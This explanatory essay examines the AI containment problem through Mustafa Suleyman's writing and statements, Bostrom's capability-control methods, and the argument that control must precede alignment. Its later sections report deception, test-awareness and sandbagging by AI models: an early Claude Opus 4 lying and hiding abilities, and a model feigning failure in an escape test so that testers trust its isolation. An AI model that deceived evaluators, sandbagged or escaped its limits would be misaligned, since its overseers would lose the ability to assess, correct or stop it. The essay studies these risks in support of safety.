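# The containment problem as framed by AI industry leaders

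## What is the containment problem, and who raised it?

The containment problem is the question of how people can keep the power to limit or stop a technology that spreads easily, acts by itself and may come to outperform them. It applies to several technologies, including synthetic biology, but most of the argument since 2023 has concerned artificial intelligence (AI). Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, put the problem at the centre of *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar. He has since demanded that nobody in his industry release a very powerful AI system until they can show that people can contain it.

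Inventors have rarely kept control of what they made. Suleyman (2023), in *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, an extract from the book, gives two examples. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and refrigerator makers did not intend to create a hole in the ozone layer. AI adds two difficulties. A system can carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step, and it costs very little to copy. If such a system also became better than people at planning or writing software, anyone trying to stop it would have to overcome something more capable than themselves. Researchers use the term "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system.

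Suleyman has spent most of his career building the technology he wants to contain. He founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023) recalls that their goal was to replicate human intelligence. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and started Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. In March 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that Suleyman was joining to lead Copilot, the company's AI assistant (*Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*). Until late 2025 a deal with OpenAI restricted how far Suleyman could push Microsoft's own research, according to Bloomberg (2025). After the companies revised the deal, he announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. GeekWire's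 *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure, elevating former Snap exec* reported that a reorganisation in March 2026 made that team his main job. He therefore knows the technology from building it, but he also has an interest in the outcome, because his team competes with the companies he asks to accept limits.

### Models, weights and release

An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model does its tasks well. After that, anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

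Who can stop a model depends largely on who holds its weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some of them and switch the model off. If the developer instead releases the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies later. Users can also retrain their copy of such an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

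Deployment means making a model available to users outside the developer. Internal use means staff running the model inside the company before deployment. The distinction matters because a rule about deployment doesn't cover internal use, and a model that can break into computers could break into the company's own network before it is deployed.

Alignment, a different kind of safeguard, means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want, so that it does no harm even where it could. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the essay that introduced his new team, Suleyman (2025) explained "contain" as secure and control, and "align" as making the system care enough about humans not to harm them. A system may have one safeguard without the other. Engineers can contain a model whose aims are bad, or run a well-behaved model without containment, in which case safety depends entirely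 on whether they judged its behaviour correctly.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance across most or all intellectual tasks. The term has no agreed threshold, and Suleyman has defined it in more than one way. In the essay he described a system that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. A month later he told Bloomberg that the industry means a system that can outperform all humans combined at everything. Under this much more demanding definition, a company can continue for longer before any promise about superintelligence applies to it. Suleyman himself wants to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, very capable AI that stays subordinate to people, has limited autonomy and keeps mostly to particular domains, such as medical diagnosis.

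### Kennan, Bostrom and Suleyman on "containment"

Many readers will know the word "containment" from the Cold War. George Kennan, an American diplomat, used it in an article for the July 1947 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, which he signed "X" because he still worked for the State Department. *George Kennan and the Long Telegram*, from the journal's publisher, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), quotes his call for a "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". The fuller text in CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Cold War* shows that he wanted steady, long-range policy rather than sporadic reactions to events.

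Shapiro (2023) drew the parallel in a *Guardian* piece, *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, describing the book as a warning about "technological expansionism". The comparison partly holds, because Kennan and Suleyman both have in mind a long effort to keep something within limits, with no decisive victory. But Kennan expected the effort to end once steady pressure had caused Soviet power to break up or mellow, whereas Suleyman expects the need for containment to become more acute as a technology grows more powerful.

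In writing about AI safety the word had a narrower use before *The Coming Wave*, namely the confinement of a single AI system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its place in a larger scheme in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided the ways of controlling an advanced AI into capability control, which restricts what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do; an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, sets out the contrast. Confinement belongs to capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises the main methods:

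- Boxing reduces contact between the system and the outside world to a minimum.
- Stunting holds down the system's abilities, or the information it receives.
- With tripwires, developers test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary.
- Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its own goals.

All of these limits have drawbacks. A system with no contact with the world is useless, and a clever system may infer a great deal from very little information. Technical containment consists of limits like these, placed on one system from outside.

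The reading-group notes also contain an objection that leads directly to Suleyman's wider sense of "containment". Confining one AI only delays the problem, because someone less careful can build an unconfined one that overtakes it.

In 2023, Suleyman defined containment as the "ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in public use. In some circumstances it includes stopping a technology from spreading. For most purposes he meant guardrails, a set of interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms. He warned readers against picturing a "magic box" that seals a technology away, though he thought such a measure might suit rogue malware or pathogens. By this definition, a society has not contained a dangerous model if one developer keeps it perfectly isolated while another gives away an equivalent. In the 2025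 essay, he explained "contain" more narrowly, in a sense close to Bostrom's capability control.

### The four levels

In the book, Suleyman proposed ten steps towards containment, which P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* lists. Some fall into four levels of action: technical safety research, company governance, state regulation and international treaties. Others, such as audits or a culture of admitting failures, apply across these levels.

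An imaginary case makes the levels easier to tell apart. Suppose a company has trained a frontier model that is very good at hacking. It finds previously unknown flaws in software and writes programs that exploit them. Hospitals and banks would like to have the model so that they can find their own flaws first, but thieves would like to have it too.

At the technical level, engineers put limits on the system itself. They run it on computers with no internet connection, let it examine only code that the customer owns, record what it does and keep a way to stop it mid-task. The model may be able to get around these limits, because they are partly software and its greatest strength is finding flaws in software.

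The company adopts a rule for releasing a model. Its staff decide in advance which test results would keep the model off the market or restrict it to vetted defenders, then test whether it can break into a realistic copy of an office network. A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of such rules, and a capability threshold is the level of ability at which the rules require more safeguards or a halt. These rules bind only the company that wrote them, and it can change them when a competitor gets ahead.

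Legislators can make the rule law, so that every developer in the country has to test for hacking ability and show the results to a regulator, who can fine the company or block the release. Suleyman considered regulation essential but not enough. He wrote that it does not stop determined wrongdoers or accidents, and does not change states' strategic reasons for wanting the technology.

A national law also applies only within the country's borders. If a developer abroad publishes the weights of an equally good model, the hospitals face the same attackers as before. Governments would therefore have to agree, for example, to forbid the open release of such models and to let one another check. They might also use a choke point, a part of a supply chain where a few actors can slow everyone else, such as the making of advanced chips. But governments also have strong reasons to resist such limits,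 since their intelligence services would like to own a model that breaks into computers.

In their review of *The Coming Wave* for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) accept Suleyman's account of the problem but fault him for resting his hopes on the nation-state. They regard the international level as decisive, arguing that almost anyone could eventually use Chinese or American advances, so no single state should expect to contain them alone. By 2025 Suleyman was making a similar case, writing that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to work together indefinitely on containment and alignment.

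### The release condition

This broad idea led to a more specific demand, the release condition, which requires developers to show that an AI system is containable before they deploy it. Suleyman put it most directly in December 2025, when Mishal Husain of Bloomberg asked him whether Microsoft would hold back a superintelligence tool until the company was confident it could control it. He said yes, and added that containment and alignment were "necessary prerequisites" and that everybody in the industry had to accept that idea.

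Suleyman also thought his position was new in the industry, which is doubtful. On 6 November 2025, the day he published his essay, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that "obviously" no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. Bostrom had made a related point in 2014. According to a summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he held that control methods must be in place before a system reaches superintelligence, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards. Suleyman did go further than OpenAI's statement in one respect. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he pledged to halt the development of a threatening system as well as to withhold it from users.

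The choice of verb matters because a ban on deploying a system still allows internal use, while a ban on developing or building it does not. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that Suleyman used the strictest verb in an interview with Axios on 30 November 2026, saying "if we can’t align it we should not build it". He also referred to alignment instead of containment, and the two require different evidence. A developer can show that a system is contained by showing that the limits around it hold, but showing that it is aligned requires evidence about how the system will behave when nothing limits it.

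Almost anyone in the industry can agree with statements like these. To become a working rule, the release condition needs a stated test, someone to apply it, and a consequence when a system fails. Medicine licensing has all three. The manufacturer runs clinical trials, an agency judges the results, and the manufacturer may not sell the drug without the agency's approval. For the hacking model, a test of technical containment might be to instruct it to break out of its isolated computers and see whether it can. The developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator might judge the result. Failure might mean a delay, a release to a few vetted customers, or no release.

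Suleyman's 2025 statements meet these requirements unevenly. He was clearest about the consequence, which is to stop work. For a test, he named three abilities that raise the risk (setting its own goals, improving its own code and acting autonomously) and called for audits and for companies to declare publicly how close they had come to these abilities. He did not say what level would require a company to stop. In the essay, he asked who should decide ("who makes that assessment?") but did not answer.

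By September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had called for AI development to slow down, as had leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies, Holmes reported in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. He proposed voluntary slowdowns, so each company would still decide for itself whether his warning applied to its next model.

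## Why did The Coming Wave call containment both impossible and necessary?

The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". Suleyman intended the contradiction. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could hold back AI and synthetic biology (the design and engineering of living things), but that letting them spread uncontrolled would be ruinous. In the following chapter, he tries to resolve the contradiction with ten steps. Whether they succeed depends largely on what he means by containment, because he uses the word in both a strong and a weak sense.

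### What would count as containment?

Suleyman's main definition of containment, reprinted from chapter 3 in Rowe's *From the Page* (2025), covers everything from limiting a technology to shutting it down. The glossary adds the ability to monitor it. Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, a collection of quotations from every chapter, includes a more practical version. Suleyman writes that, in most cases, people need to be able to stop a particular use, change the direction of research or deny the technology to anyone who would use it to do harm. He also accepts that controlling a technology means controlling the people and societies behind it.

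Technical measures are only the innermost layer of containment. A reader's review on LibraryThing's *Mustafa Suleyman* page quotes Suleyman's examples for AI: air gaps (keeping a computer off every network), sandboxes (closed test environments), simulations and off switches. He surrounds these with a culture among developers that accepts limits, and then with legal and political controls.

The guardrails that Suleyman wanted for most purposes are containment in a weak sense, in which a technology may spread as long as people keep enough control to prevent it from doing more harm than good. But he judges the historical record by a much stricter standard. He does not count the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, or the moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons as "containment proper," because neither stopped a whole wave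 of general-purpose technology.

In chapter 13, after describing the guardrails, Suleyman repeats that containing the coming wave is "not possible in our current world". So he does not quite reconcile the two chapter titles by applying "not possible" to stopping a wave and "must be possible" to guardrails. His wording allows that containment might be possible in a world with better institutions, and the ten steps describe what people would have to change to get there.

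### Why he expected AI to spread

The Coming Wave uses "wave" to mean the worldwide spread of a generation of technology built around a general-purpose technology, such as writing or steam power, that makes many other inventions possible. Suleyman cites a study that counted 24 general-purpose technologies in human history. According to the passages in Principus, seven emerged in the ten thousand years up to 1000 BCE, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years. He explains their spread by demand. People want the technology, makers find cheaper ways to produce it, and lower prices bring in more buyers. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars by 1893, but car sales rose enormously after Henry Ford began building the Model T on an assembly line, and the world now has about 2 billion combustion engines.

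Suleyman thought AI and synthetic biology would be harder to contain than cars because they share four features.

Asymmetry means that a small group or a single mistake can have disproportionately large effects. Suleyman's example comes from a seminar he attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor showed that a machine for printing DNA cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and could fit on a garage bench, and concluded that a single person probably had the capacity to kill a billion people. The audience didn't want to believe it. Suleyman calls this reaction "pessimism aversion", the habit of avoiding frightening conclusions.

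The Coming Wave uses "hyper-evolution" to mean very fast improvement. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022. In less than ten years, developers increased the computation used to train the best AI models about a billionfold. Legislators need years to draft and pass a law, so the technology it describes may be outdated by the time it passes.

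A technology is omni-use if people can use it for almost any purpose. In 2020 researchers used an AI system to search 100 million molecules and found a new antibiotic, halicin. Someone could run a similar search for poisons. A government that wants to ban searches for poisons but allow searches for antibiotics has to control what people do with the system, which is much harder than controlling who owns one.

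Autonomy means that a system acts without constant supervision, in ways its makers cannot always predict. Suleyman thought this was what really set the new technologies apart from earlier ones. All technologies are to some extent asymmetric and useful for several purposes, but a car or a printing press does not choose its next action.

These features explain why containment would be difficult. Suleyman then describes the motives that would lead people to build the technologies anyway. Governments fear falling behind their rivals, and China has an explicit strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. Scientists want to publish, and DeepMind found early on that the chance to do so was a key factor in where leading researchers chose to work. Investors want profits, inventors want status, and societies need better medicines and cleaner energy.

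Suleyman singles out rivalry between states from this list. A government could, at least in theory, restrain private business, research and inventors' egos, but it cannot get rid of its rivals.

### The printing press and the bomb

To support his claim that containment is impossible, Suleyman cites past attempts to stop technologies, all of which failed in the long run. P2P Foundation lists resistance to the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a device that sped up weaving), as well as efforts by Tokugawa Japan and the Qianlong emperor of China to keep out foreign technology.

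*The Coming Wave* includes the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing among its cases. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, describes them as a thwarted attempt to limit the effects of the press, aimed at Arabic writing in particular. Printing did eventually arrive, but the sultan did not license a press for Turkish books in Arabic script until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Some historians doubt that the sultans ever issued a general ban. If there was no such ban, low demand for printed books may explain much of the delay, and the case is weak evidence about whether bans work.

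Tokugawa Japan restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries. Suleyman counts this as a failure because the restrictions eventually gave way, but almost any policy fails by that standard, and even a twenty-year delay would be a remarkable achievement for AI policy. He is less strict in his own proposals, where he counts slowing AI down for a limited time as a success because it lets other safeguards catch up.

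In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs write that professional historians would find the wave metaphor simplistic. One reason is that a wave moves by itself, whereas a technology spreads because particular people buy, subsidise, adapt or stop resisting it. Suleyman partly agrees, since he rejects the idea that technology has a built-in destiny and explains its spread by demand. A more serious weakness is his sample of 24 general-purpose technologies. Scholars recognise such technologies largely by how widely they spread, so it is no surprise that all 24 did. Finding out how often people succeed in containing technologies would also require counting the ones that stayed rare.

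Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of containment. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that they date from the same decade as the first jet engines, microwave ovens and electronic computers, nearly all of which have since spread throughout the world, yet only nine countries have the bomb. Suleyman credits the nuclear powers' deliberate policy of non-proliferation and the great cost and complexity of the weapons. The history in Asterisk suggests that policy deserves much of the credit, because the knowledge of how to build a bomb did not stay secret for long, and determined countries of modest means, such as Pakistan and North Korea, were able to build one.

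This supports containment more than Suleyman allows, because governments can limit a weapon even after the knowledge of how to make it has spread. But the lesson doesn't transfer easily to AI. A bomb has very few buyers and almost no peaceful use, and a government can't make one by copying a file. The nuclear case also concerns possession, and limiting the number of owners doesn't control what they do. Suleyman writes that the architects of the atomic bomb could not have stopped a nuclear war.

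Suleyman is more critical of the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, which he counts among rare and often flawed "glimmers of containment". *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, a paper on arms control, argues for valuing them more highly. The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty on a large scale, but only Syria had recently claimed to possess such weapons, and scientists could not openly admit to working on them. According to the paper, this has probably greatly reduced the weapons' effect on world affairs. A treaty that is sometimes violated may therefore still meet the weak standard for containment, even though it fails Suleyman's strong one.

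Laboratory accidents support his pessimism better. The SARS virus has escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, including four times from the same one in Beijing, even though staff are supposed to handle it under strict biosafety rules. In 2007 a leaking pipe at Britain's Pirbright Institute, which has some laboratories at the highest biosafety level, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that cost £147 million. These failures happened even though the people running the laboratories wanted containment, knew what they were containing and had rules for it. An AI developer that relies on isolating a dangerous system has a similar problem, made harder because a capable system may look for ways to escape.

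### Catastrophe, surveillance and the narrow path

Suleyman argues that society cannot choose to live without containment, however difficult it is, because of what he calls the dilemma. If AI and synthetic biology spread without control, he expects that sooner or later somebody will use or mishandle them with catastrophic results, such as an engineered pandemic. Governments could try to prevent this by watching everyone all the time, but he regards total surveillance as a disaster too.

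After a catastrophe, frightened citizens would demand more surveillance to prevent another, and to provide it, governments would remove checks on their own power. Suleyman expects smaller failures to have a similar effect, each making it easier to justify more control.

He also considers giving up the new technologies altogether. He thinks states and companies would be unlikely to agree to this, and that a society that stopped innovating would decline and perhaps collapse, because it would lack new tools to deal with an ageing population, a warming climate and scarce resources. He concedes that some readers may count stagnation as a third danger and call the problem a trilemma.

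Suleyman's remaining option is "the narrow path", a balance between openness and closure that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia. He thinks the chance of staying on it shrinks as the technologies become cheaper and more powerful. The argument so far shows why people should want such a path, but he relies on his proposals to show that one exists.

### The ten steps

Suleyman arranges the steps as concentric circles, starting close to the technology and widening to society as a whole. Principus and Mitcham and Fuchs quote the main requests:

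1. On technical safety, he asks for an "Apollo program" for AI and biology, with much more direct funding. He also wants a law that makes companies spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety, a share that Shapiro gives as 20 per cent. The hardest task is a reliable off switch. Suleyman admits that nobody knows how to build one for a technology that exists in many copies and might resist.
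2. Audits should let outsiders verify that the safety measures work. He proposes government-funded teams that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, checks on who is buying access to powerful models, and screening of all DNA synthesis.
3. Choke points should buy time. His main example is the American export controls of October 2022 on advanced chips, and he notes that six companies dominate large-scale cloud computing.
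4. Critics should become makers. People who worry about AI should help to build it, since he thinks that writing opinion pieces gives them too little influence over how it turns out. Developers, for their part, carry the main responsibility for proving that what they make is safe.
5. Businesses should adopt legal structures that combine profit with a social purpose. Suleyman calls this incredibly hard in practice, and his own attempts at Google had failed.
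6. Governments should build technology themselves, so that they understand it, and allow only licensed developers to produce the most sophisticated AI systems. They should also move taxes from labour to capital. He gives the average American tax rate as 25 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on equipment and software.
7. Alliances should lead to an agreement comparable to the nuclear treaties, negotiated with adversaries as well as friends. As a start he suggests an international AI Audit Authority.
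8. The culture of technology companies should change so that they report failures promptly and think before they publish. Suleyman wants scientists to have something like the Hippocratic oath, and he names autonomy and recursive self-improvement (an AI system improving its own code) as boundaries that developers should not cross.
9. Popular movements should put pressure on everyone else. He mentions citizens' assemblies, and observes that when people say "we" can fix technology, no such "we" yet exists.
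10. Coherence means making the other nine reinforce one another.

Suleyman says that no step is enough alone, but it is mostly the inner circles that depend on the outer ones. An off switch helps only if the person running the system wants to use it. An audit changes little unless a government or a customer acts on the result, and a licence doesn't bind a developer in a country that requires none. The plan is therefore most specific about the steps engineers can take by themselves, and vaguest about the treaties and movements that the rest of the plan depends on.

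The Coming Wave calls for a ban on open-source release of powerful AI models, and Suleyman is unusually blunt about the political cost. He writes that stopping their spread "means real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", and admits that he is not always sure where the right balance lies.

### Does "must be possible" mean that it is?

The need for containment does not make it possible, just as a patient may need a cure that does not exist. Suleyman's dilemma shows how bad failure would be but gives no evidence about the chance of success, and most of his evidence on that chance suggests that containment is unlikely to succeed. Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book supports the "not possible" thesis.

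The sentence makes more sense as advice. If both alternatives are ruinous, even a small chance of containment is worth a great effort, and people who assume they will fail won't make that effort. But this argument also assumes that the attempt won't itself cause one of the disasters, and that the result without containment really would be catastrophe or dystopia. The reviewers give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

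The passage on censorship bears on whether attempting containment is safe. Shapiro did not know exactly what Suleyman meant by it and disliked the sound of it. The LibraryThing reviewer, who gave the book five stars, raised a related worry that some person, gang or cult will always be willing to do the wrong thing, and could think of no way to manage them except draconian surveillance. If one such group is enough to cause a catastrophe, and stopping them all takes total surveillance, there is no path between catastrophe and total surveillance. Suleyman can avoid this conclusion only by accepting that some attempts will get through and preparing to survive them. He goes some way towards this when he praises the plan of Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to delay and detect biological threats and defend against those that arrive anyway.

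Worley thinks that Suleyman overstates the threat if containment fails and leaves out the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. Shapiro suggests that another "AI winter", a long period when progress stalls and funding dries up, could give people time to adjust. None has come in the three years since he wrote. His other example, human gene editing, has held up better. After a Chinese scientist revealed in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a court sentenced him to three years in prison and colleagues around the world condemned him. Shapiro knew of no similar case since. Ordinary law and disapproval can evidently restrain some uses of a technology without either catastrophe or a police state. They probably work best when the result is hard to hide, and a copied AI model is easier to hide than a child.

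Mitcham and Fuchs also criticize the steps themselves, many of which seem naive to them, above all the proposed Apollo programme. They borrow a distinction from the economist Richard Nelson, who contrasted putting a man on the moon with raising people out of poverty. The moon landing was difficult, but everyone could agree on what success would look like. International AI safety is what planners call a "wicked problem", in which people disagree about the goal and each attempted solution changes the problem. The comparison is fair for the programme as a whole, though perhaps not for every part of it, since engineers can test an off switch on a particular system. Mitcham and Fuchs also doubt that the European Union or the United States could lead the world to common rules, and wonder whether Suleyman's hope for this reflects the pessimism aversion he warns against.

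Shapiro asks why companies would divert money to safety research when they are rushing to market, and how anyone would enforce a treaty against proliferation. A law on research budgets would require companies to fund safety research, but legislators would need a reason to slow down their own industry. Suleyman has no comparable way to enforce a treaty. Shapiro adds that if AI is going to solve climate change, as Suleyman hopes, it might solve the containment problem too. This point is less persuasive, because people would have to trust an AI system before relying on its plan for controlling AI.

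### Suleyman's reply

Suleyman anticipates some of this in the book, where he writes that he wants nothing more than to be wrong about how hard containment is, and calls his contradictory attitude the most honest one available. He defended this attitude at more length in September 2023 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. In the episode, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, the interviewer, Wiblin, pointed out that the book called for slowing down while Inflection, Suleyman's company at the time, was building one of the world's largest supercomputers.

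Suleyman replied that training a bigger chatbot was not dangerous in itself. He thought the main threat was the spread of power to large numbers of people, and that the danger of systems escaping control was about a decade away. He argued that other companies would build the models whether or not he took part, and that taking part gave him a voice in the rules. He said he would step back from autonomy and self-improvement when it became necessary.

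The claim that others will build it anyway is the weak point. It may well have been true of Inflection, a company of about 40 people. But The Coming Wave says the same reasoning makes containment impossible, because every developer and government can say it of the others, and if the leading few all act on it, they make it true. Suleyman's promise to step back later has the same problem, since his competitors would still be there then.

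He also told Wiblin that people worried about safety should build systems that carry out their intentions: "You have to actually make it in practice to prove that it's possible". He was talking about alignment, and his example was Pi, Inflection's chatbot. Inflection had deliberately made Pi less general than its rivals, and Suleyman said none of the known tricks for getting round a chatbot's rules worked on it. A working example is a better argument than "it must be possible", and the book lacks one. But Pi could show only that one company had kept one product within limits, while containment, as Suleyman defines it, also depends on what everyone else builds and gives away.

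When someone compared restricting open-source AI to trying to stop the rain by catching it in your hands, Suleyman called the comparison "absolutely spot on". He still thought that people had to discuss restrictions, though he admitted that restrictions would benefit a well-funded company like his own. He had future models in mind, and thought it was good that Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released in 2023, was publicly available. So he wanted to allow the models of 2023 and forbid some later generation, but he did not say which capabilities would get a model forbidden.

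### How would anyone know?

The same gap appears throughout the book. It comes closest to a test when it describes contained technology as technology "whose modes of failure are known, managed, and mitigated", with the means of governing it growing as fast as its capabilities. To apply this test, an inspector would have to list the ways a system might fail and check the safeguards against each. But the glossary defines the containment problem as technology's tendency to spread and to have effects that are "impossible to predict or control". By that definition, nobody can foresee the important failures, so the inspector could not complete the list. A reviewer on GreaterWrong, a site that carries posts from AI safety forums, found Suleyman mostly vague even about what failure would look like.

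Suleyman might answer that he never promised containment would be finished. He compares contained technology to liberal democracy, an equilibrium that people have to maintain and defend forever. This is sensible as a description of society, but it makes containment awkward to use as a condition for releasing a product, because someone has to decide on a particular day whether to release it. Aviation regulators combine that kind of decision with continuing oversight, certifying an aircraft before it carries passengers and inspecting it for as long as it flies. *The Coming Wave* calls for equivalent institutions, with testing before deployment, licensed developers and a duty on makers to prove safety, but it does not specify what result a system must achieve to pass.

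## Why say that control must come before alignment?

In January 2026 Suleyman argued in a post on X that companies building superintelligence were confusing containment, which limits what a system can do, with alignment, which makes it care enough not to harm people. He said they had the order wrong and containment had to come first. *Microsoft AI CEO*, a news article about the post, quotes his reasons: "You can't steer something you can't control", and alignment without containment is "the equivalent of asking nicely". He was using containment in its narrower, technical sense. By the end of the year he had instead made alignment a condition for building a system at all.

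### What changed between November 2025 and November 2026

When Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team on 6 November 2025, he wanted developers to create both containment and alignment alongside superintelligence, and to be able to prove that both worked. He did not rank the two tasks, but his essay asked how people would contain, "let alone align", a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are, which suggests that he thought alignment was harder. He added that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer to how they would do it. He kept part of the wider meaning that containment had in *The Coming Wave* (2023), since he expected all of humanity to take part, but he now applied it to a system that might improve itself indefinitely rather than a technology that spreads from one owner to the next.

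On the day of the essay, he also said that future gains in performance would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI). "We are also pursuing RSI, and we should," he says in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). In the book, he had called RSI a boundary that developers should not cross. A company that intends to cross that boundary can promise only to have safeguards in place when it does, so the choice of safeguards matters much more.

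Suleyman gave containment and alignment equal rank in the Bloomberg interview, which TelecomTalk dates to 12 December 2025, calling both "red lines" for releasing a superintelligent tool. He also pledged to halt development of any system that might "run away from us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. He had therefore already extended his demand from release to development, though only for systems that might escape. To support the pledge, he cited Microsoft's reputation, telling Bloomberg that the company was 50 years old and very careful, and that 90 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, used its products. A good record is a reason to believe that Microsoft would keep a promise, but outsiders also need to know when the promise applies.

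Suleyman's January post, which LatestLY (2026) reported on the 11th, put containment ahead of alignment. But later in 2026 he again listed containment as one goal among several, saying on the podcast *Decoder* that he wanted AIs to be "controllable, contained, accountable, aligned tools that serve humanity", according to The Verge's *Mustafa Suleyman, CEO of Microsoft AI, said it’s “really, really dangerous”*.

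In the Axios interview of 30 November 2026, he said that if developers cannot align a system, "we should stop entirely because the goal here is to improve human wellbeing". Taken literally, this is much stricter than the pledge of the previous December. It would forbid building a system with bad aims even if engineers could contain it, whereas the pledge's rule on development covered only systems that might escape.

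Suleyman may not have meant "aligned" so literally. According to The News International, Ina Fried of Axios had asked him how companies should keep AI aligned with human well-being, so he may simply have repeated the word from the question. International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026) used "controlled" instead in its headline, as if the two words meant the same. The interview is good evidence that he now demands a complete stop, but weaker evidence that he no longer treats containment as the first requirement.

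### The case for limits first

Suleyman has mostly stated his view in short remarks. Written out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can yet verify what a very capable AI system values.
2. People can check the limits around a system without knowing what it values.
3. If developers can verify only one of two safeguards, they should not depend on the other.
4. Developers should therefore have working limits in place before they trust a system's values.

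The first premise has good support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, collects examples in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic released in May 2025, lied about its goals, hid its abilities and left itself secret notes. MIRI also cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which models recognised that they were being tested and behaved well in order to pass. A developer who sees good behaviour in such a test can't tell whether it comes from good values or from the model knowing about the test.

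The problem is harder for systems beyond human ability, because nobody has yet had one to examine. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work. But he sees no compelling evidence that they will still work as systems go from human-level to superhuman, according to Reed's summary of an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded with him in June 2026. Irving thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, which would leave little time to find such evidence.

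The second premise is plausible for ordinary limits. An engineer can test them by looking for a network connection, trying to copy the weights without permission, or using the off switch during a task. A working off switch stops the system whether or not it is aligned.

The claim that control must come before alignment makes sense as a rule about evidence. Until the limits on a model have passed their tests, its developer should not count the model's good behaviour as a reason to release it. The claim can't be about timing, because developers shape a model's values during training, before customers use it.

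Suleyman's remark about steering can be read as another argument for putting control first. Developers steer a model mainly by training it, and training sometimes goes wrong. If they can stop the system, they can find the mistake and train it again; otherwise, the first serious mistake is permanent. On this reading, containment is valuable because it lets people attempt alignment more than once.

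### What if the system can defeat its limits?

A limit holds only if the system cannot get past it or does not try to. For a weak system, the first condition is enough. As systems become better than engineers at finding flaws, it gets harder to show that they cannot escape, so people have to rely more on alignment to keep them from trying. Containment was supposed to protect people when they could not verify a system's values, but for a sufficiently capable system it seems to depend on those values.

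A commenter on the EA Forum post *The control problem* expected that containing AI as it gains intelligence would be "a fraught exercise". The commenter therefore preferred to work on alignment, making systems that would do good even outside containment.

The objection also weakens the second premise. MIRI warns of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. Suppose a model is excellent at breaking into computers but hides this ability. When testers tell it to escape from its isolated machines, it fails, and they conclude that the isolation works. They misjudge the limits because the model detected the purpose of the test, which is also why others misjudge values.

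Testers can partly avoid this problem by attacking the limits on their own or with other models, because the result then does not depend on the cooperation of the system they want to contain. But these tests show only that the limits withstand attackers as capable as the ones available, and a superintelligence would be more capable than all of them. Suleyman would restrict systems to particular domains, which he expects to make both containment and alignment easier.

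The usual reply is that containment and alignment are complements, and in most of his statements Suleyman asks for both. Banks try to hire honest clerks and still lock the vault. How much the second safeguard adds can be put as a product:

probability of a harmful escape = probability that the system has harmful aims × probability that a system with harmful aims gets past the limits

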